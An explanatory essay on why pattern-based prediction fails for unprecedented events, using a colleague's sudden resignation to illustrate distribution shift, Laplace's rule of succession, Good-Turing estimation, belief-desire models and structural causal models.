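# Why statistical prediction fails on unprecedented events

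## The problem: a person says something they have never said before

In statistical prediction, a forecaster looks for regularities in a record of past cases and expects the next case to follow them. Insurers set premiums and supermarkets order bread this way, and it mostly works. It has difficulty with unprecedented events, meaning events of a kind or size that do not occur in the data the predictor learned from. Pattern-based prediction relies on the regularities alone, with no stated account of what produced them. The main alternative is a causal model, which describes what causes what and can be used to work out the effect of a change. A causal model of a person is usually a belief-desire model, in which the person's actions follow from what they believe and want.

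Suppose a manager meets a colleague every week and opens with "How are things?" For 400 meetings, over roughly eight years, the colleague says that things are fine, or busy, or much the same. At the next meeting the colleague says, "I have resigned."

### Two ways of going into the meeting

A pattern-based predictor uses the 400 past answers to predict another of the same sort at that meeting. A more sophisticated one might detect that the answers get shorter before holidays, or that "busy" is more common in March, and then predict the wording of an ordinary answer rather well. Those patterns would not help it predict a resignation, because none of the 400 answers includes one.

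Someone with a belief-desire model asks instead what the colleague wants from the job, whether she thinks she is getting it, and whether anyone has offered her another one. A manager who knows that she lost a promotion in the spring and that her partner now works in another city has a reason to expect news. The model can improve the forecast on the morning of the meeting only if the manager has some evidence like this about what she believes and wants. Without it, the manager will predict "fine, busy" like everyone else.

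Daniel Dennett (1971) called this method of prediction the "intentional stance" in *Intentional Systems*. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the steps. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, then works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on its beliefs to further its goals. Anyone who sees a mouse with a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another can predict, without any record of the mouse's earlier behavior, that it will go toward the cheese. When such a prediction fails, people first revise their idea of what the other person knew or wanted (she must not have heard, or she must care less about the money) and only later doubt that she is rational. Dennett considers it an exception to rely on a person's recorded response patterns, which observers do when the stance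 keeps failing to predict that person's behavior.

Dennett lists several limits of the stance. It cannot predict a stock trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words, though it may do well on a coarser question, such as whether the politician will side with the unions against his own party. People are also not perfectly rational, and they forget things. Past behaviour also may not reveal the beliefs and goals the stance relies on. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even when a competent agent always picks the option it believes is best, its past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new setting, because different beliefs can lie behind the same behaviour. For example, a colleague who has given four hundred polite answers may be contented, or may have wanted to leave since their second year.

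### Four ways to be wrong

A predictor can go wrong over this meeting in four ways, and they come apart in practice.

A statistical prediction can give a colleague's resignation the wrong probability. A low probability can be correct, since most people do not resign in most weeks. A forecaster who gave a low probability every week could be entirely right and still be surprised on the day the colleague resigned. A probability of zero would be wrong, and so would a low probability from a manager who had read the colleague's application to another firm.

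A predictor that relies heavily on 400 uneventful answers will tend to mistake "I have resigned" for a joke, a mishearing or a remark about somebody else, since each of those fits the earlier pattern. A belief-desire model favors taking the statement as true, because people know what would follow from telling their manager such a thing and seldom say it with a straight face unless they mean it. Dennett counts a person's "unextorted word" as the best evidence of what they want. In one of his examples, a listener overhears a woman on the telephone repeating that her caller will be home within the hour with the boss for dinner, and telling him to pick up a bottle of wine. From this one remark, the listener can predict that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle.

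Statistical prediction can get the consequences wrong. A resignation leads to a notice period, a handover, an advertisement for the post and probably a card that everyone signs. None of these appears in the 400 entries, yet any office worker could list them. Dennett makes the same point with a Cold War example in which the US Secretary of State announces that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this has happened, but anyone can say that the President will confer with the Cabinet, the Secretary will lose his duties pending investigations, and there will be a news conference, followed by editorials and then letters to the editors.

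A predictor can also keep relying on a record that no longer applies. At the meeting after the announcement, the record holds 400 cases of "fine, busy" and one exception. A few months later the colleague will not be in the room, and a predictor that nobody has updated will keep forecasting what she is about to say. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, built a measure for this kind of error. They trained models to tell where a person was in an old German silver mine from a smartphone's magnetic field readings, choosing among 95 combinations of place and walking direction. When they returned 34 months later, they could enter only part of the mine, and only 42 of the 95 combinations were still reachable. An unchanged model could still choose one of the other 53, and its answer would not be marked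 as impossible. The team therefore counted such answers separately, since an ordinary accuracy figure does not distinguish them from near misses.

An attentive human manager will typically make the first of these errors, if it was one, and avoid the other three within about a minute. The manager will be astonished, but that does little damage. A system that gave resignation a sensibly small probability and then classified the sentence as small talk would have made a more serious mistake.

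### What has changed when the record stops working

Statisticians call it a distribution shift when people use a model in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. A case unlike those in the training data is out of distribution. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, follow the usual practice of splitting such shifts into a change in the situations that occur and a change in how situations relate to outcomes.

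All winter, a barista has served a customer who always orders hot coffee. On the first warm day of the year, the customer orders it iced, as she does every summer. Her habits haven't changed, but the barista has never seen her in warm weather before. This is input shift, also known as covariate shift, in which unfamiliar situations appear but the link from situation to outcome stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, which look different but should still be labeled the same way.

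Now suppose the customer's doctor tells her to give up caffeine. The next morning the weather, the hour and the queue are the same as the day before, but she orders mint tea. The link from situation to outcome has changed, which is called mechanism change or concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) rates it the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in that link.

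Whether the resignation is mechanism change or input shift depends on what the predictor takes as its input. If the input is the manager's question, the resignation is mechanism change, because the same question now gets a different answer. If the input includes the colleague's beliefs and wants, the resignation may be input shift, because she may have received a better offer and responded to it as she would have at any time in the past eight years. Much of the appeal of belief-desire models is that they can often explain an apparent change of mechanism as the same disposition responding to a new situation. This does not always work, because people's wants also change.

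We often cannot tell from data alone which of the two has happened. The usual measure of mechanism change is the average gap, across the new cases, between the outcome under the old link and the outcome under the new one. Chen and Xia show that this average is ill-defined where a new case has no counterpart in the training data. The old data don't constrain what the old link would have given there, so the gap could take any value, and more old data of the same kind will not help. Their repair pairs each new case with old cases close to it and compares outcomes across the pairs. This is an improvement for problems with a good measure of closeness, but it is much less clear which of 400 uneventful meetings is closest to the one with the resignation.

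### New to whom?

Rare and unprecedented events are easy to confuse. If the colleague had resigned once before, in year three, and let the manager talk her out of it, a second resignation would be rare, because the record would contain one example, which is weak evidence for a forecast. Since the record contains no earlier resignation, this one is unprecedented relative to that record.

This colleague has never resigned, but millions of other people have, and a personnel department will have files on how it went. Her announcement is locally new, meaning that it is absent from her own record but present in other people's. An event is new everywhere if it appears in no record the predictor has learned from. To predict a locally new event, the predictor may need only a wider record and a judgement that this colleague resembles the people in it. That remedy is not available for an event that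 is new everywhere, because no wider record contains it.

Being new to a database is a poor guide to how hard a case will be to predict. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) tested ESM-2, a model that fills in missing parts of protein sequences, on 300 proteins added to their database in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ended. They measured each protein's distance from a sample of the training sequences, on a scale where 0 means identical in the model's internal representation and 1 means nothing in common. For correct answers, the median distance to the ten nearest neighbours was 0.17. Most new entries are related to old ones, and most of the model's correct answers were for proteins similar to its training sequences.

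The confessing Secretary of State is an intermediate case. The event as a whole is unprecedented, but its parts are not, since ministers have lost their posts before and governments have held inquiries. A defender of pattern-based prediction can fairly argue that a good enough learner would assemble the forecast from those parts without modeling anyone's beliefs. Dennett's example shows that people can make such forecasts, but it leaves open what a machine would need to match them.

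### Why held-back data does not expose the problem

The makers of a predictor normally test it before relying on it. They set aside part of the record, often at random, train the predictor on the rest, and compare its predictions with what happened in the part they set aside. If they set aside 80 of the 400 meetings in the manager's log, all 80 will be uneventful, and a rule that always predicts "no news" will get every one right. A thoughtful manager with a full picture of the colleague's ambitions will also get every one right, so the two will have the same score. This is true whether the 80 meetings are chosen at random or are the last 80 in the log.

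*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes the general form of this problem. When several predictors all do about as well as possible on one source of data, more samples from that source cannot distinguish between them, even though they may disagree wildly about anything outside it.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. Its predictions for held-back solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, made no physical sense, and was different for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model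 that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time. The researchers compare the network to Kepler, whose ellipses described orbits precisely but, unlike Newton's laws, could not be applied to other problems. The result shows that a network can predict held-back orbits almost perfectly without having learned any law of gravity, though this network was small and trained only on orbits, so larger ones may not fail in the same way.

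A milder case comes from medical imaging. Pizzochero and Ratti trained an image classifier to find breast cancer in patches of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital. They measured the chance that the classifier ranks a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one. It was 0.98 on held-back slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on slides from a second hospital, which stains its tissue differently. The second score is much more informative, because a classifier that relied on the first hospital's staining could have scored just as well on that hospital's slides. Only the second hospital's slides gave evidence that this classifier had learned something about cancer. Its errors there also lay farther from the training data than its correct answers did (a median distance of 0.19 against 0.11), and its confidence tended to drop with distance, which gave at least some warning of errors.

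The gap can be much larger. In their mine tests, Platte and colleagues found that a random split overstated performance by 0.14 when the phone changed and by 0.41 when the person carrying it changed, where a perfect score is 1. They attribute this to overlap between the short stretches of a walk that the models worked on. Neighbouring stretches share readings, so a random split puts near-copies of the training data into the test set.

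Same-source tests can be useful. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that across several kinds of shift, image classifiers that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, in a clean linear trend, though it notes obvious counterexamples. That helps someone choose between a good classifier and a mediocre one, but not between the foolish rule and the thoughtful manager, because both score perfectly on the manager's log.

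Tests that deliberately change something do help. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls these stress tests. For resignations, one could train a predictor on some employees' records and test it on the records of others, a few of whom left. Among the studies of machine learning for climate hazards in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026), 48 (35%) used a random split as a headline test and 31 (22.6%) held out a whole event; some did both. The review accepts random splits for filling gaps in familiar data, but not as support for a claim about a new event or place. Holding out other people's resignations still tests only what is locally new. To test a predictor on something new everywhere, one has to delete a whole kind of event from the training record and see how the predictor handles it, or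 wait for a new kind to occur.

Researchers have done both. The evidence includes the mathematics of frequencies and causal models, weather forecasts of record-breaking events, experiments on human choice, and tests of language models that imitate people. It also includes the histories of prediction systems that were in use when circumstances changed, and many studies in which people overruled a formula because they knew something it did not include.

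## What past frequencies say about an event that has never happened

The colleague's log records 400 meetings and no resignation, so the observed frequency of resignation is 0/400. Using that frequency directly as a forecast means assigning zero probability to her resigning next week.

Forecasters often grade probabilities with a logarithmic score. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so it is about 0.7 for a forecast of 50% and about 4.6 for a forecast of 1%. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A forecaster who puts the chance of a resignation at zero every week receives no penalty for 400 quiet weeks, then an infinite one when the resignation happens. With a weekly forecast of 1 in 402 instead, the penalties total about 1 over the quiet weeks, and the resignation adds about 6.

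This is partly a result of the scoring rule. Under a squared-error score, the penalties on the day of the resignation would be almost the same: 1.000 for the zero forecast and 0.995 for the forecast of 1 in 402. But zero is also a bad forecast because no evidence can change it. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster revises a probability by multiplying it by a factor that reflects the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. A manager who gave resignation a probability of zero would still have to give it zero after reading the signed letter.

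### Small numbers that are not zero

The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the sunrise, avoids an estimate of zero by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After S successes in T trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (S + 1)/(T + 2). If a resignation counts as a success, the colleague's chance of resigning at the next meeting is 1/402, or about 0.25%.

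In *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt give two assumptions behind the rule. Trials are independent and share the same unknown probability f of success, and before any trials, every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A quiet meeting has probability 1 − f, so after 400 of them the weight on each value of f is proportional to (1 − f)^400. The average of f under those weights is 1/(401 × 402) divided by 1/401, which is 1/402.

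By the same reasoning, the chance that she resigns rises from a quarter of one percent at next week's meeting to 52/453, or about 11%, over the next 52 meetings, and to one half over the next 401. The finite number of meetings she and the manager will have makes no difference. Zabell (1989) traces a version of the rule for an urn with a fixed number of tickets to two Swiss mathematicians in 1799, and that version gives the same chance for the next draw.

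The weak point is the assumption that all values of f are equally likely. It implies that before any meetings, she had a 50% chance of resigning at the first one, which is implausibly high. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that the assumption makes a chance between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many real processes succeed only in rare edge cases. Jeffreys' prior, another standard starting assumption, puts more weight near 0 and 1. With the same 400 meetings, it gives 0.5/401, or about 0.12%, roughly half of Laplace's figure.

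The estimate also depends on the unit of time. After one quiet year, a forecaster who counts in years gets a 33% chance of resignation in the next year, and one who counts in weeks gets about 50%. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* proposes a fix. After eight quiet years, the two estimates are 10% and 11%, so the choice of unit matters little for this colleague.

Surgeons have the same problem when they have performed an operation many times without a particular disaster. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. For the colleague's 400 weeks without the event, that is 3/400, or 0.75% a week. The 3 comes from finding the weekly probability p that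 would give a 5% chance of 400 weeks without the event. Solving (1 − p)^400 = 0.05 gives p of about 3/400, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The rule of three needs no assumption about which values of p were likely beforehand. Like Laplace's rule, it does need independent trials with a constant probability, a requirement O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. The 400 meetings also establish little. Taken alone, eight years without the colleague leaving are compatible with a 0.75% chance of leaving each week, which is a 32% chance each year.

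An upper bound makes a poor forecast, however. A manager who planned for twelve such employees at 0.75% a week would expect almost four departures a year. If the true annual rate were 15%, fewer than two would leave on average. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds like this can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. It recommends basing the starting assumption on everything one knows, which for this manager is mostly how often other people resign.

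### Which other people?

Suppose 15% of the firm's employees leave each year. If the weekly chance of leaving is constant, it is 1 − 0.85^(1/52), or about 0.31%. This is close to Laplace's 0.25% only by coincidence. The firm's rate is a much better starting point because it comes from real departures.

The colleague belongs to other groups as well. Suppose 6% of people with eight years' service leave in a year, as do 40% of people who have lost a promotion and whose partner has moved to another city. She is in both groups, but the first gives her about a 0.12% chance of leaving in a given week and the second about 0.98%, an eightfold difference. A reference class is the group of past cases whose frequency a forecaster uses as the probability of the present case. Every case belongs to many such groups with different frequencies, which philosophers call the reference-class problem.

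Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This is sensible but doesn't settle much. The firm may have had only five people who lost a promotion while their partner was moving away, and the narrowest class of all is the colleague herself, with 0 in 400. A forecaster also needs some reason to count the lost promotion and ignore the colleague's shoe size. The forecaster can check which facts went with past departures, and with thousands of files this should work well for common circumstances. For uncommon ones, the reason is usually a belief about why people leave, so the forecaster has to do some causal reasoning before counting.

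A forecaster can also combine the firm's rate with an employee's own record. One way is to treat the 0.31% as an imaginary record of 320 weeks with one resignation, and add her 400 weeks without one. That gives one resignation in 720 weeks, or 0.14%. The choice of 320 reflects a judgement about how much employees differ. If they all had the same weekly chance of resigning, her record would be irrelevant and the forecast should stay at 0.31%. If some are less likely to resign than others, her eight years in the job suggest that her chance is below average, and the forecast should fall.

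### A record that could not have contained the event

A more awkward problem with the log is that a person's record in a job can include a completed resignation only as its last entry. Until then, the count of completed resignations is zero for every employee, including those who will resign later that day, so it can't be used to tell them apart from those who will stay.

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. If the chicken had used the rule of succession to predict whether it would be fed, it would have been most confident on the morning it was killed.

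So the only information in 0/400 is the length of the record, and that length is less impressive than it looks. In the firm with 15% turnover, about 29% of new employees would get through 400 weeks without resigning even if they all had the same weekly chance of doing so. Out of a thousand new employees, that is about 290 people, and about one of them would resign the following week.

The chicken was also wrong to treat its days as interchangeable. The farmer was fattening it for slaughter, so each meal brought its death nearer, and a chicken that knew about farming would have grown more worried as the record grew longer. The colleague's case would be similar if, say, she could collect a large bonus only after eight years' service. The 400th meeting would then be very different from the 200th, even though she answered "fine, busy" at both. Every estimate so far depends on the next meeting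 coming from the same source as the earlier ones, which nothing in the log can confirm.

Laplace added to his sunrise calculation that someone who understood what regulates the days would be far more confident of another sunrise than the count of past sunrises alone allows. Knowing the cause can also lower a forecast, since someone who knows why a farmer feeds his chickens would be less confident that the feeding will continue than the count of past feedings allows.

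### How often something new turns up

The estimates above all concern an event the forecaster has already thought of. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, that covers events nobody has listed. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 12 of the colleague's 400 answers occurred exactly once (such as "somebody stole my bicycle"), the chance that her next answer is new is about 12/400, or 3%.

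The answers already in the log give an estimate of the chance of an answer that is not in it. An answer that occurs only once among the 400 would have been new to someone who had heard only the other 399. This is true of 12 of them, so if the next meeting is like the others, about 3 percent of the answers there should be new. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the mistake that this estimate prevents, which is to assume that types missing from the observed catalogue do not exist.

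The same reasoning can go further than one step ahead. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for those counts, and let t be the size of the new sample as a fraction of the old one. Good and a colleague, G. H. Toulmin, later showed that the expected number of new species is

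f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

With t = 1 and Corbet's counts up to fifteen, the formula gives 75 new species, the same number Fisher gave him. The signs alternate because f₁t counts a species again each time it turns up in the new sample, and the later terms correct for these repeats. For one more observation after 400, t is 1/400, the later terms are negligible, and the formula reduces to the Good-Turing estimate.

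When t is greater than 1, the powers of t grow quickly and the sum becomes unstable. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu fixed much of this in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) by giving the later terms less weight. They tested their estimator on *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. A random 20% of the text was enough to estimate the number of distinct words accurately.

The Good-Turing estimate assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations carries no information. This doesn't hold for someone reading *Hamlet* from start to finish, because new characters and scenes bring new vocabulary. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) tests its estimators on texts in their true order and, where it makes sense, on 100 random shuffles, and it justifies the shuffling only as far as exchangeability holds. Order might also matter a good deal in the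 colleague's case, but Good-Turing gives 3% regardless of when the 12 unusual answers came. If they all came in the first year, when she and the manager were getting to know each other, 3% is probably too high for next week. If they all came in the last 20 meetings, 3% is far too low, and the manager ought to be asking what is going on.

The 3% doesn't contradict Laplace's 0.25%, because it covers any new answer, including a stolen bicycle, and not only a resignation. The two figures would be consistent if about one in twelve new answers were a resignation, but the log doesn't contain enough information to tell whether that is so.

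### The poem with nine new words

The best-known forecast of this kind estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Efron and Thisted (1976) counted 31,534 different words in his known works, of which 14,376 appeared only once and 4,343 appeared twice. From these counts they concluded that he knew at least 35,000 more words, but nobody could check that figure.

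A possible check turned up in 1985, when Gary Taylor, a Shakespeare scholar, asked the Bodleian Library in Oxford for a manuscript collection. Time's *Shall I Die?* reported that the collection contained a nine-stanza love poem under which an anonymous copyist had written Shakespeare's name. Thisted and Efron tested the poem in *Did Shakespeare Write a Newly-Discovered Poem?* (1987), and *Shakespear's New Poem* (2021), a statistics tutorial, reproduces their figures.

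The poem has 429 words, against 884,647 in the known works, so t is about 0.000485. Multiplying t by the 14,376 words Shakespeare used only once gives 6.97, so if he wrote the poem, it should contain about seven words that appear nowhere else in his work. It contains nine. When seven are expected, chance alone produces nine or more about a quarter of the time, so the forecast did well. The method also predicted 4.21 words that he had used exactly once before, and the poem has seven.

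Thisted and Efron concluded that the poem fitted Shakespeare's usage about as well as four poems he certainly wrote, but hardly anyone now believes that he wrote it. Elliott and Valenza write in *The Claremont Shakespeare Clinic* that they and their students spent years applying the tests to other candidates for the authorship of Shakespeare's works, until Valenza showed that the tests were useless on such short samples when compared with Shakespeare's poems alone. They later got two of the three tests to work on poems by using the plays for comparison, but they still consider the 1987 argument fatally weak for a text this short.

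The original comparisons already suggested that a count of new words is weak evidence of who wrote a poem, probably because several Elizabethan poets used unusual words at similar rates. Given its overall number of uncommon words, a poem by Christopher Marlowe should have had 10.12 new words if Shakespeare had written it, and it had 10. *The Phoenix and the Turtle*, which is Shakespeare's, should have had 7.89 and had 14. These results undermine the test of authorship more than the arithmetic behind it. But the nine new words found against a forecast of seven are weaker support for the method than they first appear, because Shakespeare probably didn't write them.

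The forecast also relied on stable conditions. Sams and Matthews point out in *On the use of Thisted & Efron's technique to determine authorship* that the method assumes Shakespeare's use of words stayed constant throughout his career. Matthews later said this unfinished draft contained major errors, but the objection is sound. Even a perfect forecast of seven new words could not have been used to identify any of them. Past frequencies can be used to estimate how often something new will occur while conditions hold steady, but not what it will be or when conditions will change.

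### New sentences from old parts

A model can partly predict what a new event will be by building the forecast from smaller pieces. Suppose a simple program learns from the log only how often each word follows another. One answer in 20 begins with "I", and "have" follows "I" a quarter of the time, mostly in sentences like "I have a cold". "Resigned" follows "have" one time in 50, because the colleague once mentioned that two people in accounts have resigned. The program multiplies 1/20 by 1/4 by 1/50 and gives a 1 in 4,000 chance that her next answer begins "I have resigned", although she has never said it.

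Large language models use the same multiplication but take far more of the preceding text into account. At each step in producing text, the model scores every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula that always gives a number above zero. Any sentence that the tokens can spell therefore gets some probability, however small, and the model avoids the infinite penalty for assigning zero.

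A method that produces a probability doesn't necessarily produce the right one. The program's 1 in 4,000 reflects how the colleague's words fit together, and it would be the same whether or not she had an offer from another firm. It also applies to only one wording. She might say "I'm leaving" or "I handed in my notice this morning", so a forecast of her resignation has to add up the probabilities of every way of announcing it and exclude the jokes. The program would also give a probability to "two people in accounts have a cold", which is new too but unimportant.

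A large model has one clear advantage over the little program: its training text probably contains thousands of resignations by other people, often with the circumstances that led up to them. The colleague's announcement is therefore new only relative to her own record. If the model has both her 400 answers and that wider record, its forecast depends on how much weight it gives each. This is the reference-class problem again, except that training has set the weights and forecasters can't easily inspect them. Only testing the model's forecasts against what real people do can show whether the weights are any good.

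## What a causal model of a person adds, and what it leaves open

A belief-desire model starts from the colleague's reasons for staying or leaving, which none of the estimates from counting used. It needs a formula to turn those reasons into a probability. The standard one, which economists call the logit rule, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(utility), where exp is the exponential function. An action's utility is a number that measures how much the person wants what they believe the action will lead to. With two actions, only the difference in utility matters. If the utilities are equal, each action has a 50% chance. If one action's utility is 1 unit higher, the odds in its favor are about 2.7 to 1, and each further unit multiplies the odds by 2.7. The formula describes someone who usually, but not always, picks the option with higher utility.

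Suppose that in an ordinary week, resigning is worth 7 units less to the colleague than staying. Her chance of resigning that week is exp(−7)/(1 + exp(−7)), or 0.09%. Then another firm makes her a good offer, and resigning becomes worth 1 unit more than staying. Her chance of resigning is now exp(1)/(1 + exp(1)), or 73%. A manager who knew about the offer would go into the meeting expecting her to resign, even though the log would look the same as before.

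Most managers would not know about the offer. If she has a good one in 0.5% of weeks, someone who cannot see offers has to average over weeks with and without one, and 0.005 × 73% + 0.995 × 0.09% is 0.46%. This is hardly better than the frequency estimates of 0.25% from her own record and 0.31% from the firm's turnover. If the assumed numbers are right, a forecaster who gives 0.25% every week gets an average penalty of about 3.0 per 100 weeks under the logarithmic score, and one who gives 0.46% gets about 2.9. A forecaster who sees each offer as it arrives gets 1.0, so nearly all of the gain comes from seeing the offers.

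Indirect evidence of the cause also helps. Suppose the colleague wears a suit to work in half of the weeks when she has an offer and in 2% of other weeks. When she wears one, the chance that she has an offer rises from 0.5% to 11%, and the chance that she resigns rises to about 8%, eighteen times the chance in an average week. A firm with records of what thousands of employees wore could find the link between suits and resignations without any theory of why people wear suits, but few firms keep such records.

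The accuracy of the formula's predictions depends on the utilities put into it. Her chance of resigning in a week without an offer would be 0.25% if resigning were usually worth 6 units less than staying, and 0.03% if it were worth 8 units less. The log is little help in choosing between these values, because the probability of 400 weeks without a resignation is 9%, 16% and 20% under gaps of 6, 7 and 8 units. The formula is also known to handle similar options badly. If a second firm made her an identical offer, the formula's probability that she leaves would rise from 73% to 84%, though the second offer would probably make very little difference to her.

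### Working backwards from the resignation

After the colleague says "I have resigned", the manager can use the same numbers to estimate the chance that she had an offer. Weeks with both an offer and a resignation make up 0.37% of all weeks, and weeks with a resignation but no offer make up 0.09%. By Bayes' rule, the chance is 0.37 out of 0.46, or 80%.

An explanation found this late can still improve the manager's next predictions. Given an 80% chance that she has an offer, the manager has reason to ask where she is going and whether more money would change her mind. Suppose a retention bonus is worth 3 units to her. In a week with an offer, leaving would go from 1 unit better than staying to 2 units worse, and the chance that she resigns would fall from 73% to 12%. The manager can't use the 1/402 estimate to predict the effect of a bonus, because the calculation didn't include bonuses.

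The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed the research form of this inference, called inverse planning. As *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes it, researchers first build a forward model that simulates how a roughly rational person perceives, plans and acts. They then invert the model with Bayes' rule to infer which beliefs and preferences probably led to the observed behaviour.

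A single action can be informative under this method. Suppose the manager thinks the colleague is equally likely to be mildly or strongly attached to the firm. Given a good offer, she would leave 73% of the time if she is mildly attached and 12% of the time if she is strongly attached. The manager then learns from a friend in recruitment that she recently turned down a good offer. The log entry for that week, "fine, busy", did not mention it. Bayes' rule raises the chance that she is strongly attached from 50% to 77%, and the chance that she accepts the next good offer falls from 43% to 26%.

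Inverse planning models can closely match observers' inferences about other people's beliefs, preferences and costs. This is good evidence that people reason in roughly this way, but it doesn't show how often they are right about the person they are watching.

The method also needs more than behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes planning as using a model of the world and a goal to work out what to do, and inverse planning as using behaviour and a model of the world to work out the goal. A manager with only a log of 400 meetings has the colleague's behaviour, but must find out how she sees her situation from somewhere else. Even an observer who knows how the world works can't fully determine a person's goals without knowing what they would do in several different environments, and the manager has watched the colleague in only one job.

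### Seeing a change and making one

A manager with only the log cannot tell whether offers matter to the colleague. Suppose they made no difference, and resigning were always worth about 5.4 units less to her than staying. Her chance of resigning would then be 0.46% every week, the same as the average in the original example, so this account would fit the log as well as the original one. But if a competitor decides to make her a good offer next week, the original account gives a 73% chance that she resigns, while this one still gives 0.46%.

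Researchers describe this kind of ambiguity with structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from other variables and hidden influences, together with a probability distribution over the hidden influences. No variable may influence itself, directly or through other variables. For the colleague, the rule could be that she resigns whenever the utility of leaving, minus the utility of staying, plus her mood that week, is above zero. If her mood follows the logistic distribution, this rule gives the same probabilities as the exp formula. Her mood then exceeds 7 in 0.09% of weeks and −1 in 73% of them.

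An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing whatever normally determined it. To work out its effects, one replaces the rule for that variable with a constant and leaves all the other rules alone. Suppose people in an office tend to update their CVs when they are thinking of leaving, so an updated CV gives their manager some reason to expect a resignation. If the personnel department then orders everybody to update their CVs by Friday, the order replaces the usual rule, and next week an updated CV will no longer be evidence that someone may resign. The old correlation also doesn't show whether the order itself will make anyone leave.

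### Two models that agree on every observation

An observer who sees offers, answers and everything else that is recorded can still face the same ambiguity. Bellot and colleagues show this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, numbered 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. A variable Z, for blood pressure, is 1 for types 1 and 4 and 0 for the rest. The outcome is 1 if good and 0 if bad. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works, and the observer knows this too.

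The hospital now wants to use the system on patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1 for everyone. The table gives the outcomes under two structural causal models, A and B. Each pair lists the outcome of treatment 0 first.

| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual outcomes, both models | Model A with Z fixed at 1 | Model B with Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
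| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The models agree on every patient under usual conditions, so data from those conditions cannot distinguish them. Once Z is fixed at 1, the expected utilities of treatments 0 and 1 are 0.2 and 0.8 in model A, and 0.8 and 0.4 in model B. A system guided by model A would therefore choose treatment 1, and one guided by model B would choose treatment 0. An observer who has watched the system for years and seen the results of both treatments cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

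The models still give the same predictions for types 1 and 4, because Z was already 1 in those patients and the second drug changes nothing for them. They differ only for the other three types, which nobody has seen with Z at 1. Chen and Xia found this gap in the usual measure of mechanism change.

### When past behaviour rules out a choice

Sometimes the record does allow a firm prediction. Bellot and colleagues prove the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision in the new setting. A decision is ruled out if some other decision beats it in every model that fits the record.

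In the treatment example, the test for ruling out treatment 0 works by assuming the worst. The observer counts treatment 1 as a failure in every patient whose Z would not have been 1 anyway, and counts treatment 0 as a success in all of them. If treatment 1 still comes out ahead, no model that fits the record can favour treatment 0. Writing d for the rival decision, d* for the one under suspicion and z for the value that the intervention sets, the condition without any further information about the patient is

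P_d(z, good) − [P_d*(z, good) + 1 − P_d*(z)] > 0

Here P_d(z, good) is the share of patients under decision d who had the value z and a good outcome. With the numbers in the table, the test for treatment 1 gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. Swapping the treatments gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 1 either. When the condition fails, as it does here, one can always construct two models that fit the record but favour different decisions.

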